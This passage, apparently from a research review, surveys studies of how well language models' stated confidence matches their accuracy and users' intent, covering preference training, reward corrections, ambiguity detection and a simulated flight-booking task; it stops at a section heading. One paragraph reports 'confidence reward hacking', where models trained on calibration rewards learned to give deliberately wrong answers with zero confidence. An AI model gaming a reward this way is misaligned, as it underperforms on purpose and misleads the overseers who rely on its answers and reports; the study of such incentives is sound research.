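Stated confidence can rise while calibration error falls if accuracy rises faster than confidence. If a model is overconfident in every group of answers, its ECE is its average confidence minus its accuracy, so adding ECE to accuracy gives the average confidence. On that assumption, average confidence rose by one point, from about 92.6% for the SFT model to about 93.7% for the PPO model, while accuracy rose by almost five points. The effect is larger on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, when the models write out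 their reasoning. Implied confidence was near 100% for both models (98.5% and 99.6%), but accuracy rose from 55% to 74%, so ECE fell from 0.44 to 0.26.

These figures also show overconfidence before preference training. When the SFT version of Llama 3 8B answered GSM8K questions without written reasoning, it was right 12% of the time and had an ECE of 0.86, so it had little room to become more confident. The effect of DPO wasn't uniform, since a Mistral model after DPO had higher ECE than its SFT version in six of 12 combinations and lower ECE in the other six.

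The third row of the table is the best evidence that the reward model's bias reaches the language model. Plain PPO used prompts that never asked for a rating, so the reward model had no ratings to score. In the third-row variant, a quarter of the single-turn prompts asked the model to state its confidence, and the unmodified reward model scored the whole reply. Implied average confidence rose to 99.7%, and AUROC fell to 0.511, barely better than chance. The model had learned to give nearly every answer the top rating. For Llama, ECE was higher than under plain PPO in nine of the 12 combinations.

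### Correcting the reward

Leng and colleagues proposed two repairs, neither of which needs verified answers. PPO-M retrains the reward model on answers with ratings attached. For a good answer $y_c$ and a bad answer $y_r$, each with a high rating $h$ and a low rating $l$, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\bigl(R(y_c,h)-R(y_c,l)\bigr) - \log \sigma\bigl(R(y_r,l)-R(y_r,h)\bigr),$$

where $R$ is the score and $\sigma$ converts a difference in scores into a probability. It teaches the reward model to favour high confidence after good answers and low confidence after bad ones. The researchers mostly used pairs in which one answer was clearly better, because two answers to a mathematics problem can reach the same correct result by different routes, and it would then be wrong to punish confidence in the less popular one.

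PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and changes how training uses its scores. It removes the rating from the reply, scores the answer as $\hat r$, and compares that with a running average $\bar r$ of recent scores. With the stated confidence $s$ rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the reward is

$$r = \hat r + 2(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5).$$

An answer one point above the average gains a point if the model states full confidence and loses a point if it states zero confidence. The reverse is true for an answer one point below the average.

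PPO-M and PPO-C both lowered ECE on most tests without much loss of accuracy. On GSM8K with written reasoning, PPO-C lowered Llama's ECE from 0.257 to 0.155. On MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, Llama scored 8.00 after ordinary PPO, 8.05 after PPO-M and 7.87 after PPO-C. But neither method improved discrimination much. On CommonsenseQA, AUROC was 0.584 with PPO-C and 0.582 with ordinary PPO, so most of the gain came from lowering confidence overall. An adaptation of PPO-M for DPO improved discrimination more. For a Mistral model on GSM8K with written reasoning, it lowered ECE from 0.42 to 0.19 and raised AUROC from 0.53 to 0.72.

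The PPO-C reward is not a proper scoring rule. Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of scoring a point above the average and a 30% chance of scoring a point below it. The expected adjustment is $0.8(s-0.5)$, which is highest when the stated confidence $s$ is 1, so the model does best by reporting 10 out of 10 rather than 7. The repairs also use a reward model's score as the standard, so they tie confidence to how well people are likely to rate an answer, which is only a stand-in for whether the answer is true.

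### Base models and post-trained models in 2026

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, repeated the comparison in the GPT-4 plots with six open-weight models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. They tested the base and post-trained versions of each model on MMLU. They also tested the post-trained version with and without its chat template, the markup that labels each message as the user's or the assistant's, because earlier studies had always changed the training and the format together.

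When confidence was measured by token probabilities, post-training raised average ECE by 13.1 percentage points, and the chat template added another 2.7. The increase varied widely between models, with ECE rising from 0.06 to 0.11 for Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.06 to 0.42 for Gemma 3 4B. Unlike in Leng and colleagues' Llama results, calibration error grew even though accuracy improved in all six cases.

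The researchers then asked the models explicitly for their confidence, as P(True), as a percentage, and as a phrase from "very low" to "very high". The figures below average the researchers' ECE results over the six models.

| Confidence measure | Base model | Post-trained, in chat format |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability of the answer letter | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| P(True) | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Stated percentage | 0.39 | 0.61 |
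| Stated phrase | 0.34 | 0.50 |

Calibration was worse after post-training for every model on every measure. But the base models' stated percentages were already far off, unlike token probabilities, which were nearly right before post-training made them worse. The calibration levels are not comparable with those of Leng and colleagues, because the model in this experiment had to rate all four options of each question. Three of the options are wrong, so a habit of stating high numbers does much more harm here.

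Preference training is only one of several stages in post-training, and it may not be the main cause of the miscalibration. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis by Zhu and colleagues that traced most of the miscalibration to instruction tuning and synthetic training data.

Nakkiran and colleagues measured confidence by sampling replies and grouping them by meaning. They found that base models were well calibrated on open-ended questions, although nobody had trained them to be. Their proposed explanation is based on the loss that base models minimize, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the text that actually came next. Suppose a model puts 90% on one answer in cases where that answer is right 70% of the time. Its average loss on the choice is 0.76, and lowering the 90% to 70% would reduce it to 0.61. If such an easy improvement were available, training should already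 have made it.

The improvement is easy only if the model can predict, before it starts to write, how its probability will divide among the possible answers. It probably can for a short question about a capital city, but it can't if it first has to work through a long calculation. Nakkiran and colleagues found that written reasoning broke the calibration, as did instruction tuning by reinforcement learning, which replaces the loss with a reward. On their account, good calibration is a by-product of one training objective, so there is no reason to expect it to survive a switch to another.

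### Overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones

Users mostly interact with models that have already had preference training, and they can see a model's confidence only if the model states it. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. They preregistered the study, committing to the main analyses before collecting the data. Across six sets of questions, the models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time.

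The nine-point gap combines overconfidence on some tests with underconfidence on others. On logic problems from the US law school admission test, Llama 3.1 8B stated 89% confidence in its answers and got 34% of them right. On reading questions from the SAT, o3 stated 76% confidence and got 98% right. Psychologists have long known this pattern in people as the hard-easy effect. Accuracy drops sharply as questions get harder but confidence drops only a little, so confidence is too high on hard tests and too low on easy ones. The average gap across several tests therefore depends on how hard the chosen tests are.

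Michael and colleagues built LifeEval, a test in which only the difficulty varies. Each question gives a person's sex and current age. The model guesses the age at which the person will die and gives the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The correct probability comes from US life tables. On average, the models gave 34% for the one-year margin, where the correct figure was just under 10%, and 81% for the 20-year margin, where it was 92%.

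Models that reason before answering did much better on this test, with an average ECE of 0.04 against 0.15 for the others. Some had evidently memorized the life tables, since DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro used specific values from them in about 71% of their replies. Memorization can't be the whole explanation, because Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4 hardly ever used such values and still had ECEs of 0.04 and 0.06.

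Michael and colleagues suggest that RLHF may add to overconfidence if users like assured answers. This is a conjecture, because they did not test any model both before and after training. Comparisons that do cover both stages also need care because of the hard-easy effect. Training that raises accuracy makes the same test easier for the model, which by itself shifts the model towards underconfidence. ECE could then stay the same even if stated confidence rose.

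### Ownership and commitment

A model's confidence in an answer depends partly on who appears to have given it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed post-trained models a question with an answer either in the assistant's message, as if the model had written it, or in the user's message. On MMLU, models assigned the same answer higher confidence when it appeared to be their own. The average difference was 16 percentage points for P(True), 18 for stated percentages and 27 for stated phrases. ECE was also higher when the answer appeared to be the model's own. GPT-5.2 showed the same tendency, with differences of 8, 11 and 22 points.

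Only one of the four options on an MMLU question is correct, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. Depending on the measure, the totals ranged from about 135% to 243% when the answers were presented as the user's, and from 198% to 315% when they were presented as the model's own. Presenting answers as the user's therefore reduces overconfidence but doesn't remove it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend it as a correction that requires no retraining.

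They interpret the difference as an "ownership bias", in which the model treats having apparently given an answer as evidence for that answer. Sycophancy would have had the opposite effect, making the model more confident in what the user said. Some of the difference may come from wording, since the prompts for percentages used "your answer" in one case and "the answer" in the other. The same bias may have inflated one of Michael and colleagues' results. When they tested whether models recognize invented answers, they told the model that it had written the answer itself. Claude Sonnet 4 stated 96% confidence on average, although about half of the answers were false.

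Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, examined how stated confidence relates to what a model does next. A model first answered a question and rated its confidence. Later, given its answer again, it either committed to it, so that a fictitious user would receive it, or abstained by replying "I don't know". The model had no information about this choice when it gave the rating. Kumaran calculated how well the rating separated right answers from wrong ones, and commitments from abstentions.

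Across eight models, stated confidence predicted the later decision better than it predicted correctness, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average. Temperature-adjusted token probability showed no reliable difference between the two. In the four models that answered without extended reasoning, token probability also predicted correctness better than stated confidence did, with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80 compared with 0.51 to 0.68.

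The gap alone is weak evidence, because it could arise even if stated confidence were purely an estimate of correctness. If the model abstained whenever that estimate fell below 50%, the rating would predict every abstention perfectly but predict correctness only as well as the estimate allowed. To rule this out, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probability could account for. If the remainder were only noise, it should predict neither abstention nor correctness. For ratings on a labelled scale in the four non-reasoning models, the remainder predicted abstention with a median AUROC of 0.64, while the median for correctness was 0.49, no better than guessing.

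This test assumes that token probability captures nearly all the information the model has about whether its answer is correct. That is plausible for the four non-reasoning models but more doubtful for the four reasoning models, whose stated confidence often predicted correctness better. The internal activations of Gemma 4, one of the non-reasoning models, provide some support. Kumaran trained simple classifiers on activations from just after the model had answered, before any mention of abstaining. The classifiers predicted its later decision whether to abstain with an AUROC of about 0.94, and whether its answer was correct with an AUROC of about 0.66.

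AUROC measures how well ratings separate correct answers from incorrect ones, so these results don't show how much the ratings overstated accuracy. They do suggest that a stated confidence of 90% is partly an estimate of truth and partly a readiness to stand by the answer. A reward model that scores confident replies higher could plausibly increase that readiness without changing the estimate. Nobody has shown that it does, since Kumaran tested only instruction-tuned models.

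### Rewards that train calibration

Developers can also reward calibration directly. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies training in which the model answers a question, states a confidence $c$, and receives a reward $f(c)$ if the answer is right and $g(c)$ if it is wrong. The reward depends on a check against a correct answer, not on a person's preference.

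Using a proper scoring rule as the reward can favor deliberately wrong answers when the model also chooses the answer. For example, suppose the reward is the Brier score with its sign reversed, so that higher is better. A model whose best answer has a 30% chance of being right has an expected score of −0.21 if it gives that answer and states 30% confidence. If it deliberately gives a wrong answer and states 0%, it gets 0, the highest possible score. Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking, and in their experiments models learned to do it on some questions.

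Adding one point for a right answer removes the incentive. If $p$ is the chance that the answer is right, the expected reward is then

$$p\,\bigl[1-(1-c)^2\bigr] - (1-p)\,c^2 = p^2 - (c-p)^2.$$

The expected reward is highest when $c = p$, where it equals $p^2$, so it grows with accuracy. For the model whose answer has a 30% chance of being right, the expected reward is now 0.09 if it answers honestly and 0 if it gives a wrong answer on purpose. Tan and colleagues work out the general conditions for a reward of this type. It must be proper, and when the stated confidence is almost zero, it must be at least as high for a right answer as for a wrong one.

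Many rewards meet these conditions but differ in how they penalize overestimates and underestimates. The table uses the paper's formulas to show the expected loss when the true chance is 70% and the model states 90% or 50%.

| Reward | Loss for stating 90% | Loss for stating 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0 | 0 |
| "Overconfidence-4" | 0.018 | 0.024 |
| Brier plus one point | 0.040 | 0.040 |
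| "Brier-log hybrid" | 0.130 | 0.047 |

All but the first give the model the highest expected reward when it states exactly 70%. A model that cannot hit that target will tend to err in the direction that loses less reward. The "Brier-log hybrid", which gives $c$ for a right answer and $c + \ln(1-c)$ for a wrong one, penalizes overstatement nearly three times as much as understatement. Tan and colleagues trained models on mathematics and reading questions with rewards from across this range, and the models' stated confidence tended to err in the predicted direction.

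Whether reinforcement learning makes a model overconfident therefore depends on the reward. A reward for correctness alone does not constrain stated confidence, a reward model that favours high confidence ratings raises it, and a reward like the hybrid lowers it. Whether rewards have the same effects on a model's beliefs about what a user wants is a separate question.

### Clear questions throughout

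Tan and colleagues assume explicitly, and the other studies implicitly, that every question has a well-defined set of correct answers. The MMLU and CommonsenseQA datasets include the correct option for each question, and GSM8K answers are numbers. LifeEval involves real uncertainty about when someone will die, but what the model has to predict is clear. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only objective question answering. Like SimpleQA, all these tests therefore provide evidence about $P(a \mid d)$, not about a model's beliefs about its user.

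Leng and colleagues came closer with a prompt that asked models to rate their confidence in the "accuracy or helpfulness" of a reply. They used that wording in training on ordinary requests, such as writing an Excel formula to add up cells "if the cell is full". Whether such a reply is helpful depends partly on what the person meant by a full cell. But they measured calibration only on the six datasets with fixed answers, where a rating counted as too high only when the answer was wrong.

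## Experiments with ambiguous questions and commands

Software had to interpret what people wanted long before chat assistants existed. A bank's help system has to decide whether a message is about a lost card or a late transfer, and a digital assistant has to turn "I want to book a flight to Paris" into a program it can run. Researchers have measured calibration in both kinds of system, so some measurements of intent calibration exist. Later experiments gave ambiguous questions to general language models and came closer to measuring $P(d \mid q)$, the probability that a model gives to a reading $d$ of a question $q$. The meaning of each result depends on the reference answer and on whose intent that answer represents.

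### Choosing from a fixed list of intents

An intent classifier sorts each message into one of a fixed set of categories. Gong, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence Calibration for Intent Detection via Hyperspherical Space and Rebalanced Accuracy-Uncertainty Loss*, tested classifiers built on BERT, a language model from 2018. Their intent datasets were BANKING77, which has online banking queries in 77 categories, and HWU64, which has requests to a home robot in 64. They also used TNEWS, a Chinese text dataset with 15 categories, because they considered its task essentially the same as intent detection.

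The worst overconfidence was on TNEWS, where average confidence was 90% and accuracy was 56%. On the two intent datasets, HWU64 and BANKING77, the classifiers were right more than 90% of the time, which left much less room for overconfidence. Gong and colleagues report an ECE of 17.2 for HWU64 and 12.0 for BANKING77, but they calculated it category by category, so the figures are not comparable with ordinary ECE. For TNEWS, their calculation gives 69.7, about twice the 34-point gap between average confidence and accuracy. Their improved training method lowered the TNEWS figure to 40.0 but barely changed the other two.

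The reference answer is the single category that the dataset's labellers assigned to a message, so it represents their interpretation of what the message meant. The classifier also has an advantage over a chat assistant, because it chooses from a list of intents that was written in advance and always includes the right one. An assistant has to come up with the possible readings itself and can leave out the right one, like the agent that never considered that the user might need the logs for an audit. The categories are also coarse. A classifier could correctly file a message under "transfer money" without estimating which account the customer had in mind.

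### Translating commands into programs

A semantic parser turns a sentence into a program, so it has far more possible outputs than a model that chooses from 77 categories. Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme (2023), in *Calibrated Interpretation*, measured the calibration of parsers on four datasets. SMCalFlow and TreeDST contain conversations with a digital assistant, and Spider and CoSQL contain questions that the parser must translate into SQL, a language for querying databases. The researchers measured confidence in each token by its probability, and confidence in a whole program by the lowest probability of any token in it, on the principle that one wrong part makes the whole program wrong.

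Most of the parsers were fairly well calibrated on assistant commands. On SMCalFlow, three representative models had ECEs between 0.056 and 0.083 for whole programs. The same kinds of model were clearly overconfident on the SQL datasets. Those datasets are much smaller, but their size explains little of the difference. When the researchers retrained a small parser on only as many SMCalFlow examples as Spider has, its token-level ECE rose from 0.013 to 0.024, still far below the 0.076 it had on Spider. The parsers seemed worse at recognizing unfamiliar database questions than unfamiliar commands. As the wording became less like the training data, accuracy and confidence fell together on SMCalFlow, but confidence rose on Spider.

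Some of this overconfidence comes from the scoring method and is unrelated to intent. The main score required an exact match with one reference program, so a parser could lose credit for using single quotation marks instead of double ones. When Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme ran one parser's programs and compared the results instead, the parser looked less overconfident. Other programs were marked wrong even though they reflected legitimate readings of the request. For example, one request was for "the number of different series names and contents" in a table of television channels. The parser's program counted the names and listed the contents, but it got no credit because the reference program counted both.

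The datasets supply only one reference program per command, and it represents the dataset makers' understanding of the command, which may differ from what the speaker wanted. If the reference were what the speaker had wanted, it would be correct to mark other plausible readings wrong, and a parser that gave each of two readings 50% would be well calibrated if each turned out to be right half the time. The score also doesn't distinguish misunderstanding the command from using the wrong database column.

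Subramani, Eisner and colleagues (2025), in *MICE for CATs*, extended this work to tool calls, the short programs a language model writes to operate other software. They tested three Llama 3 models on requests covering 50 tools. Confidence based on token probabilities was badly calibrated, with a smoothed ECE between 0.18 and 0.31. A standard correction, which replaces each confidence with the model's accuracy on similar cases in a training set, lowered the error to 0.05 or less.

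The corrected confidences were still of little use for deciding whether to take dangerous actions. The researchers considered a setting where a wrong call loses nine times as much as a right call gains, so an agent should act only when its confidence is above 90%. An agent using the corrected confidences did no better than one that never acted. The researchers' own method did somewhat better by also examining how the model's output formed across its internal layers.

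The reference answers in this experiment are less direct evidence of what users want, because the dataset consists of plausible simulated requests for which GPT-3.5 Turbo identified the correct tool calls. The experiment therefore measures whether a model's confidence corresponds to how often its answers match GPT-3.5 Turbo's about what an imaginary user wanted.

### Repetition among sampled answers

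Cole and colleagues tested PaLM, a Google language model, on ambiguous and unambiguous questions. The unambiguous questions came from TriviaQA and from the part of NQ-Open that AmbigQA's annotators had marked as unambiguous. The ambiguous ones came from AmbigQA and from SituatedQA, whose questions have different answers at different times or places. For the ambiguous questions, the prompt included examples that taught the model to write out an interpretation before answering.

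The researchers compared four measures of confidence. Likelihood is the token probability of the model's output. Repetition is the number of outputs, out of ten sampled, that gave the model's default answer, the one it produces without random sampling. Diversity is one minus the ratio of distinct answers to samples. Self-verification is a form of P(True) in which the prompt includes the sampled answers as candidates. Self-verification was the worst at separating right answers from wrong ones on the clear questions, so the researchers left it out of the tests on ambiguous ones.

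The table compares the original PaLM with Flan-PaLM, a version with instruction tuning.

| Questions | Confidence measure | AUROC, original | AUROC, tuned | ECE, original | ECE, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear (NQ-Open) | Likelihood | 0.843 | 0.833 | 0.141 | 0.098 |
| Clear (NQ-Open) | Diversity | 0.814 | 0.807 | 0.152 | 0.142 |
| Clear (NQ-Open) | Repetition | 0.830 | 0.797 | 0.103 | 0.137 |
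| Ambiguous (AmbigQA) | Likelihood | 0.731 | 0.698 | 0.316 | 0.356 |
| Ambiguous (AmbigQA) | Diversity | 0.767 | 0.718 | 0.114 | 0.148 |
| Ambiguous (AmbigQA) | Repetition | 0.821 | 0.794 | 0.120 | 0.137 |

For the original model, likelihood distinguished correct from incorrect answers about as well as repetition on clear questions, but much less well on ambiguous ones. If a user required 80% accuracy, the model could answer 26% of the ambiguous questions in AmbigQA when it used repetition to decide which to answer, compared with 17% when it used likelihood.

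Likelihood is the probability of a single string, and on ambiguous questions that string often contains an interpretation as well as an answer. Strings with the same answer can differ in interpretation or wording, and longer strings tend to have lower probabilities. Repetition counts only the final answers, so it approximates $P(a \mid q)$, the sum over interpretations, and falls when the model is unsure of either the interpretation or the fact. Diversity had a slightly lower ECE on AmbigQA, but its scale depends on the number of samples. With three samples, it cannot exceed 0.67 even when they all agree, and its ECE on AmbigQA was 0.297.

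Instruction tuning raised accuracy from 52% to 66% on the clear questions and from 45% to 58% on the ambiguous ones. Cole and colleagues say that it worsened calibration when they used likelihood, but the table shows this only for AmbigQA, and the ECE for likelihood fell on the clear questions. The ECE for repetition rose a little on both sets, and AUROC fell in every row. The comparison doesn't measure the effect of preference training, because Flan-PaLM learned from example tasks and answers rather than from human choices between answers.

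These AmbigQA figures are a limited measure of calibration about intent, because the main scoring method counts an answer as right if it fits any reading the annotators wrote down. Suppose a model knows the population of both Georgias, and its samples split 60/40 between them, in the same proportion as what askers mean. Its confidence by repetition would be 60%, but the scorer would mark its answer right every time. The model would therefore have an ECE of 0.4 on questions like this one, even though its beliefs about its users were perfect.

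Cole and colleagues also tried a stricter method, which compares the answer with the annotated reading closest to the interpretation the model wrote. The model's interpretation therefore determines which question it is graded on, so it loses no marks for interpreting "Georgia" as the country when most people mean the state. Under both methods, the reference answers represent readings that annotators thought possible. Nobody recorded which reading the person who typed the question into Google meant, so the experiment has no score for $P(d \mid q)$.

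### Simulating a user's reply

Zhang and Choi (2023), in *Clarify When Necessary*, estimated a distribution over intents directly. Their method, INTENT-SIM, is meant to find the requests on which asking the user a question would help most:

1. The model reads the request and writes the clarifying question it considers most likely.
2. The model then plays the user and samples ten replies to that question.
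3. A separate model checks each pair of replies and groups them together if either one implies the other.
4. The share of replies in each group serves as the probability of that intent, and the entropy of these shares is the final score.

In one example, a user asks how many Grammy Awards Whitney Houston has, and the model asks whether the user means awards she won or awards she was nominated for. The user meant wins in 80% of the simulated replies and nominations in 20%, which gives an entropy of 0.72 bits. In another example, the model has to translate "There, on the trunk" into French. The user meant part of a car in 60% of the simulated replies and a storage chest in 40%, which gives an entropy of 0.97 bits. INTENT-SIM would ask about the trunk first because its entropy is higher.

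Zhang and Choi tested this on question answering, translation, and natural language inference, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. They allowed clarification on only 10%, 20% or 30% of the requests and used entropy to choose which. GPT-3.5, with access to the annotated readings, supplied good clarifying questions and replies for the chosen requests, so the experiment tested only the choice of when to ask. For each limit, the table shows how much of the improvement from clarifying every request was achieved. The AUROC column shows how well entropy separated requests that benefited from clarification from those that did not.

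| Task | Model | AUROC | 10% budget | 20% budget | 30% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | GPT-3 | 0.512 | 13% | 21% | 24% |
| Inference | Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.531 | 24% | 24% | 15% |
| Inference | Llama 2 13B Chat | 0.544 | 14% | 23% | 32% |
| Question answering | GPT-3 | 0.628 | 17% | 29% | 49% |
| Question answering | Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.501 | 6% | 19% | 26% |
| Question answering | Llama 2 13B Chat | 0.570 | 11% | 17% | 37% |
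| Choosing at random | | 0.500 | 10% | 20% | 30% |

INTENT-SIM had the highest AUROC of the four methods tested in four of the six settings, but the highest value was only 0.63. Zhang and Choi attribute the low scores partly to having only ten samples, which gives many requests the same entropy. They say the method beat random selection at every budget, but in four of the six rows of results it did worse than random at one or more budgets. For GPT-3 on question answering, it did almost exactly as well as semantic entropy, an earlier method that groups the model's answers instead of simulated replies, so looking directly at intents added very little in that setting.

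The datasets do not record what the original users meant, so Zhang and Choi had to reconstruct it. For question answering, they took an annotator's original answer to the Google search and found which of AmbigQA's readings it matched. For inference, they used the label that annotators chose before seeing the possible readings. Both methods identify a reading that someone actually adopted, which is better evidence of intent than a list of possible readings, although that person was a reader and not the writer. For translation, they gave the two readings equal weight.

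Their results suggest that models have some information about which readings are likely. GPT-3 answered 52% of questions correctly under the reading that the original annotator had adopted, compared with 23% when all the readings counted equally. Some of this difference could arise because uncommon readings have more obscure answers. When clarification removed the doubt about meaning, GPT-3 still reached only 62% and 41%. Its accuracy without clarification was therefore 84% of its accuracy with clarification on the adopted readings, but only 56% on all readings, as one would expect if it favoured the readings that people usually adopt.

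INTENT-SIM produces the probabilities needed to test intent calibration, but Zhang and Choi reduced them to an entropy and used it to rank requests. Halving every entropy would leave the whole table unchanged, as would swapping the probabilities of the two readings, as in the Georgia example. For question answering and inference, they had one adopted reading per request, so they could have checked how often readings with an 80% share were the adopted ones. They would have had to match each group of simulated replies to an annotated reading, which their purpose didn't require. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* similarly criticizes research on semantic entropy and related measures for mostly studying discrimination and neglecting calibration.

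The shares also differ somewhat from the model's own beliefs. Zhang and Choi sampled replies at a temperature of 0.5, which makes likely tokens even more likely. If the choice of reading depended on one token, a 60/40 belief would produce samples that split about 69/31. The simulated users may also not cover every plausible reading. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) warns that later steps suffer if a simulated user misses plausible options. For INTENT-SIM, a missing reading would lower the entropy and make the request look clearer than it is.

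### Detecting ambiguity in 2025

Cole and colleagues also tried to predict which questions AmbigQA's annotators considered ambiguous. Their best method was right 58% of the time, compared with 53% for calling every question ambiguous. They suggest that nearly all questions are somewhat ambiguous out of context, so there may be no sharp line between ambiguous and unambiguous questions.

Shi, Castellucci and colleagues (2025), in *Ambiguity Detection and Uncertainty Calibration for Question Answering with Large Language Models*, did better on three datasets that supply a passage or table with each question. They asked a model several times to list every plausible answer and counted how often each answer appeared. A small classifier, trained on six labelled examples, then judged whether the question was ambiguous from how spread out the answers were, after discarding rare ones, which are more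 likely to be mistakes. With Llama 2 70B, this method was right 65%, 62% and 71% of the time on the three datasets. Asking the same model whether a question was ambiguous gave results near chance. Measuring how often the model repeated an answer was also near chance, at 52% to 55%, probably because a model repeats itself less when it doesn't know the answer as well as when the question is ambiguous.

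Shi and colleagues studied two kinds of confidence. One is the classifier's probability that the question is ambiguous, which they report was a reliable indicator of its accuracy. The reference answer for this probability is an annotator's label, "ambiguous" or "not ambiguous", so good calibration here means knowing whether annotators see more than one reading. It doesn't require knowing which reading is likelier. The other is the confidence in a particular answer $a$,

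$$c_a \propto f_a \times P(\text{not ambiguous}),$$

where $f_a$ is that answer's share of all the answers listed. Suppose the model always lists both populations for Georgia and the classifier is 90% sure that the question is ambiguous. Before any rescaling, the confidence in the state's figure is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, although 60% of the people asking want that figure. Such a low number is a good reason to ask for clarification, but it is not an estimate of what the user wants.

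Two other papers from 2025 appear to disagree about how well models can detect ambiguity. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) found that existing measures of uncertainty work well on unambiguous questions but do little better than chance on ambiguous ones. *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) found that a simple classifier can detect ambiguity from a few of a model's neurons, sometimes from only one. This signal is present while the model processes the question, yet models often answer ambiguous questions confidently instead of asking for clarification.

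Both results could be true, because a model can contain information that doesn't appear in its outputs. If so, a confident answer to an ambiguous question doesn't prove that the model failed to detect the ambiguity.

### Coverage, consistency and accuracy

Other tests of whether models understand requests leave out probabilities. According to *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026), existing evaluations of ambiguity mostly measure how completely a model lists the possible interpretations. A model that lists both the country and the US state as meanings of "Georgia" would get full marks on such a test, even if it believed 99% of people meant the country.

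In *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, Kunievsky and Evans (2025) tested whether models respond consistently to the same intent expressed in different words. They measured how much of the variation in a model's outputs came from the intent, the wording, or neither. If a model understands its users, its outputs should vary mainly with the intent. Among five Llama and Gemma models, the larger ones usually did better, although the gains were uneven and often modest. The test uses the researchers' own grouping of prompts by intent as its reference. A model could score well while misreading ambiguous requests, as long as it misread them consistently.

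*IntentGrasp* (Yin, Li and Carenini, 2026), the largest recent test, measures accuracy. It combines 49 existing datasets from 12 domains. The researchers evaluated 20 models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. Every model scored below 60% on the full set of 12,909 cases and below 25% on a harder set of 470. On the harder set, 17 models scored below the 15.2% expected from random guessing, while the researchers estimate that people would score about 81%. Training on the benchmark's examples raised scores by more than 30 points on the full set and more than 20 on the harder one.

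The reference answers are adapted from the intent labels in the original datasets, so they reflect what those datasets' makers treated as the intent. In their abstract, Yin and colleagues give scores for models, people and random guessing but don't mention confidence or calibration. Poor accuracy alone doesn't imply overconfidence. A model that got 20% of the harder cases right would be well calibrated if it gave its answers 20% confidence, and severely overconfident at 90%.

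## Experiments in which the user's preference is known to the experimenter

Nobody knows what the people who typed AmbigQA's questions into Google meant, so researchers can't use those questions to check whether a model assigns the right probabilities to their possible meanings. Researchers can avoid this problem by simulating a user who chooses according to fixed preferences. The experimenter can then calculate how confident an assistant should be after seeing each choice.

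### The flight task

Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, had language models act as flight-booking assistants. They adapted the task from *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022), where an assistant infers a traveller's preferences from what the traveller writes. In the new version, the assistant must infer them from the traveller's choices alone.

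Each flight has a departure time, a duration, a number of stops and a price, all rescaled to between 0 and 1. Each simulated user has a weight of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 for each feature. A negative weight on price means that the user prefers cheaper flights. A flight's value to the user is the weighted sum of its features, and the user picks the flight with the highest value. There are $5^4 - 1 = 624$ possible users, excluding the one who is indifferent to every feature.

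In each of five rounds, the assistant sees three flights, recommends one, and then learns which one the user chose. It never sees the weights. After each round, the researchers test it on 100 new sets of three flights. A recommendation is right if it matches the user's choice, so guessing would score 33%.

For comparison, Qiu and colleagues wrote a program, the Bayesian Assistant, that starts by treating all 624 users as equally likely. When the user chooses flight $c$, it updates the probability of each set of weights $\theta$ by Bayes' rule:

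$$P(\theta \mid c) = \frac{P(c \mid \theta)\,P(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} P(c \mid \theta')\,P(\theta')}.$$

Here $P(c \mid \theta)$ is 1 if a user with those weights would choose $c$ and 0 otherwise.

Suppose there are only two possible users, and neither cares about departure time or stops. The thrifty user puts a weight of −0.5 on duration and −1 on price, and the hurried user puts −1 on duration and −0.5 on price.

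| Flight | Duration | Price | Value to thrifty user | Value to hurried user | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | −0.50 | −0.85 | −0.675 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | −0.95 | −0.55 | −0.750 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.60 | −0.60 | −0.600 |

The thrifty user would choose Flight 1 and the hurried user Flight 2. If each has a probability of 50% and the user chooses Flight 1, the probability of the thrifty user becomes

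$$\frac{1 \times 0.5}{1 \times 0.5 + 0 \times 0.5} = 1.$$

If users chose their favourite flight 80% of the time and each of the other flights 10% of the time, the same choice would raise the probability only to 0.40/0.45, or 89%. In the full task, one choice seldom identifies the user's preferences, even if users always choose their favourite. On average, at least a third of the 624 candidate preferences are consistent with the first choice, so more than 200 typically remain after the first round.

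The Bayesian Assistant recommends the flight with the highest average value under its current beliefs. Before the first choice in the example, that is Flight 3, a compromise that neither user would pick. The program therefore maximizes the user's expected satisfaction, which differs slightly from maximizing the chance of matching the user's choice. It was right 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five. Qiu and colleagues call this the best performance anyone could expect, but a program designed only to match the user's choice might score slightly higher.

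### Models without special training

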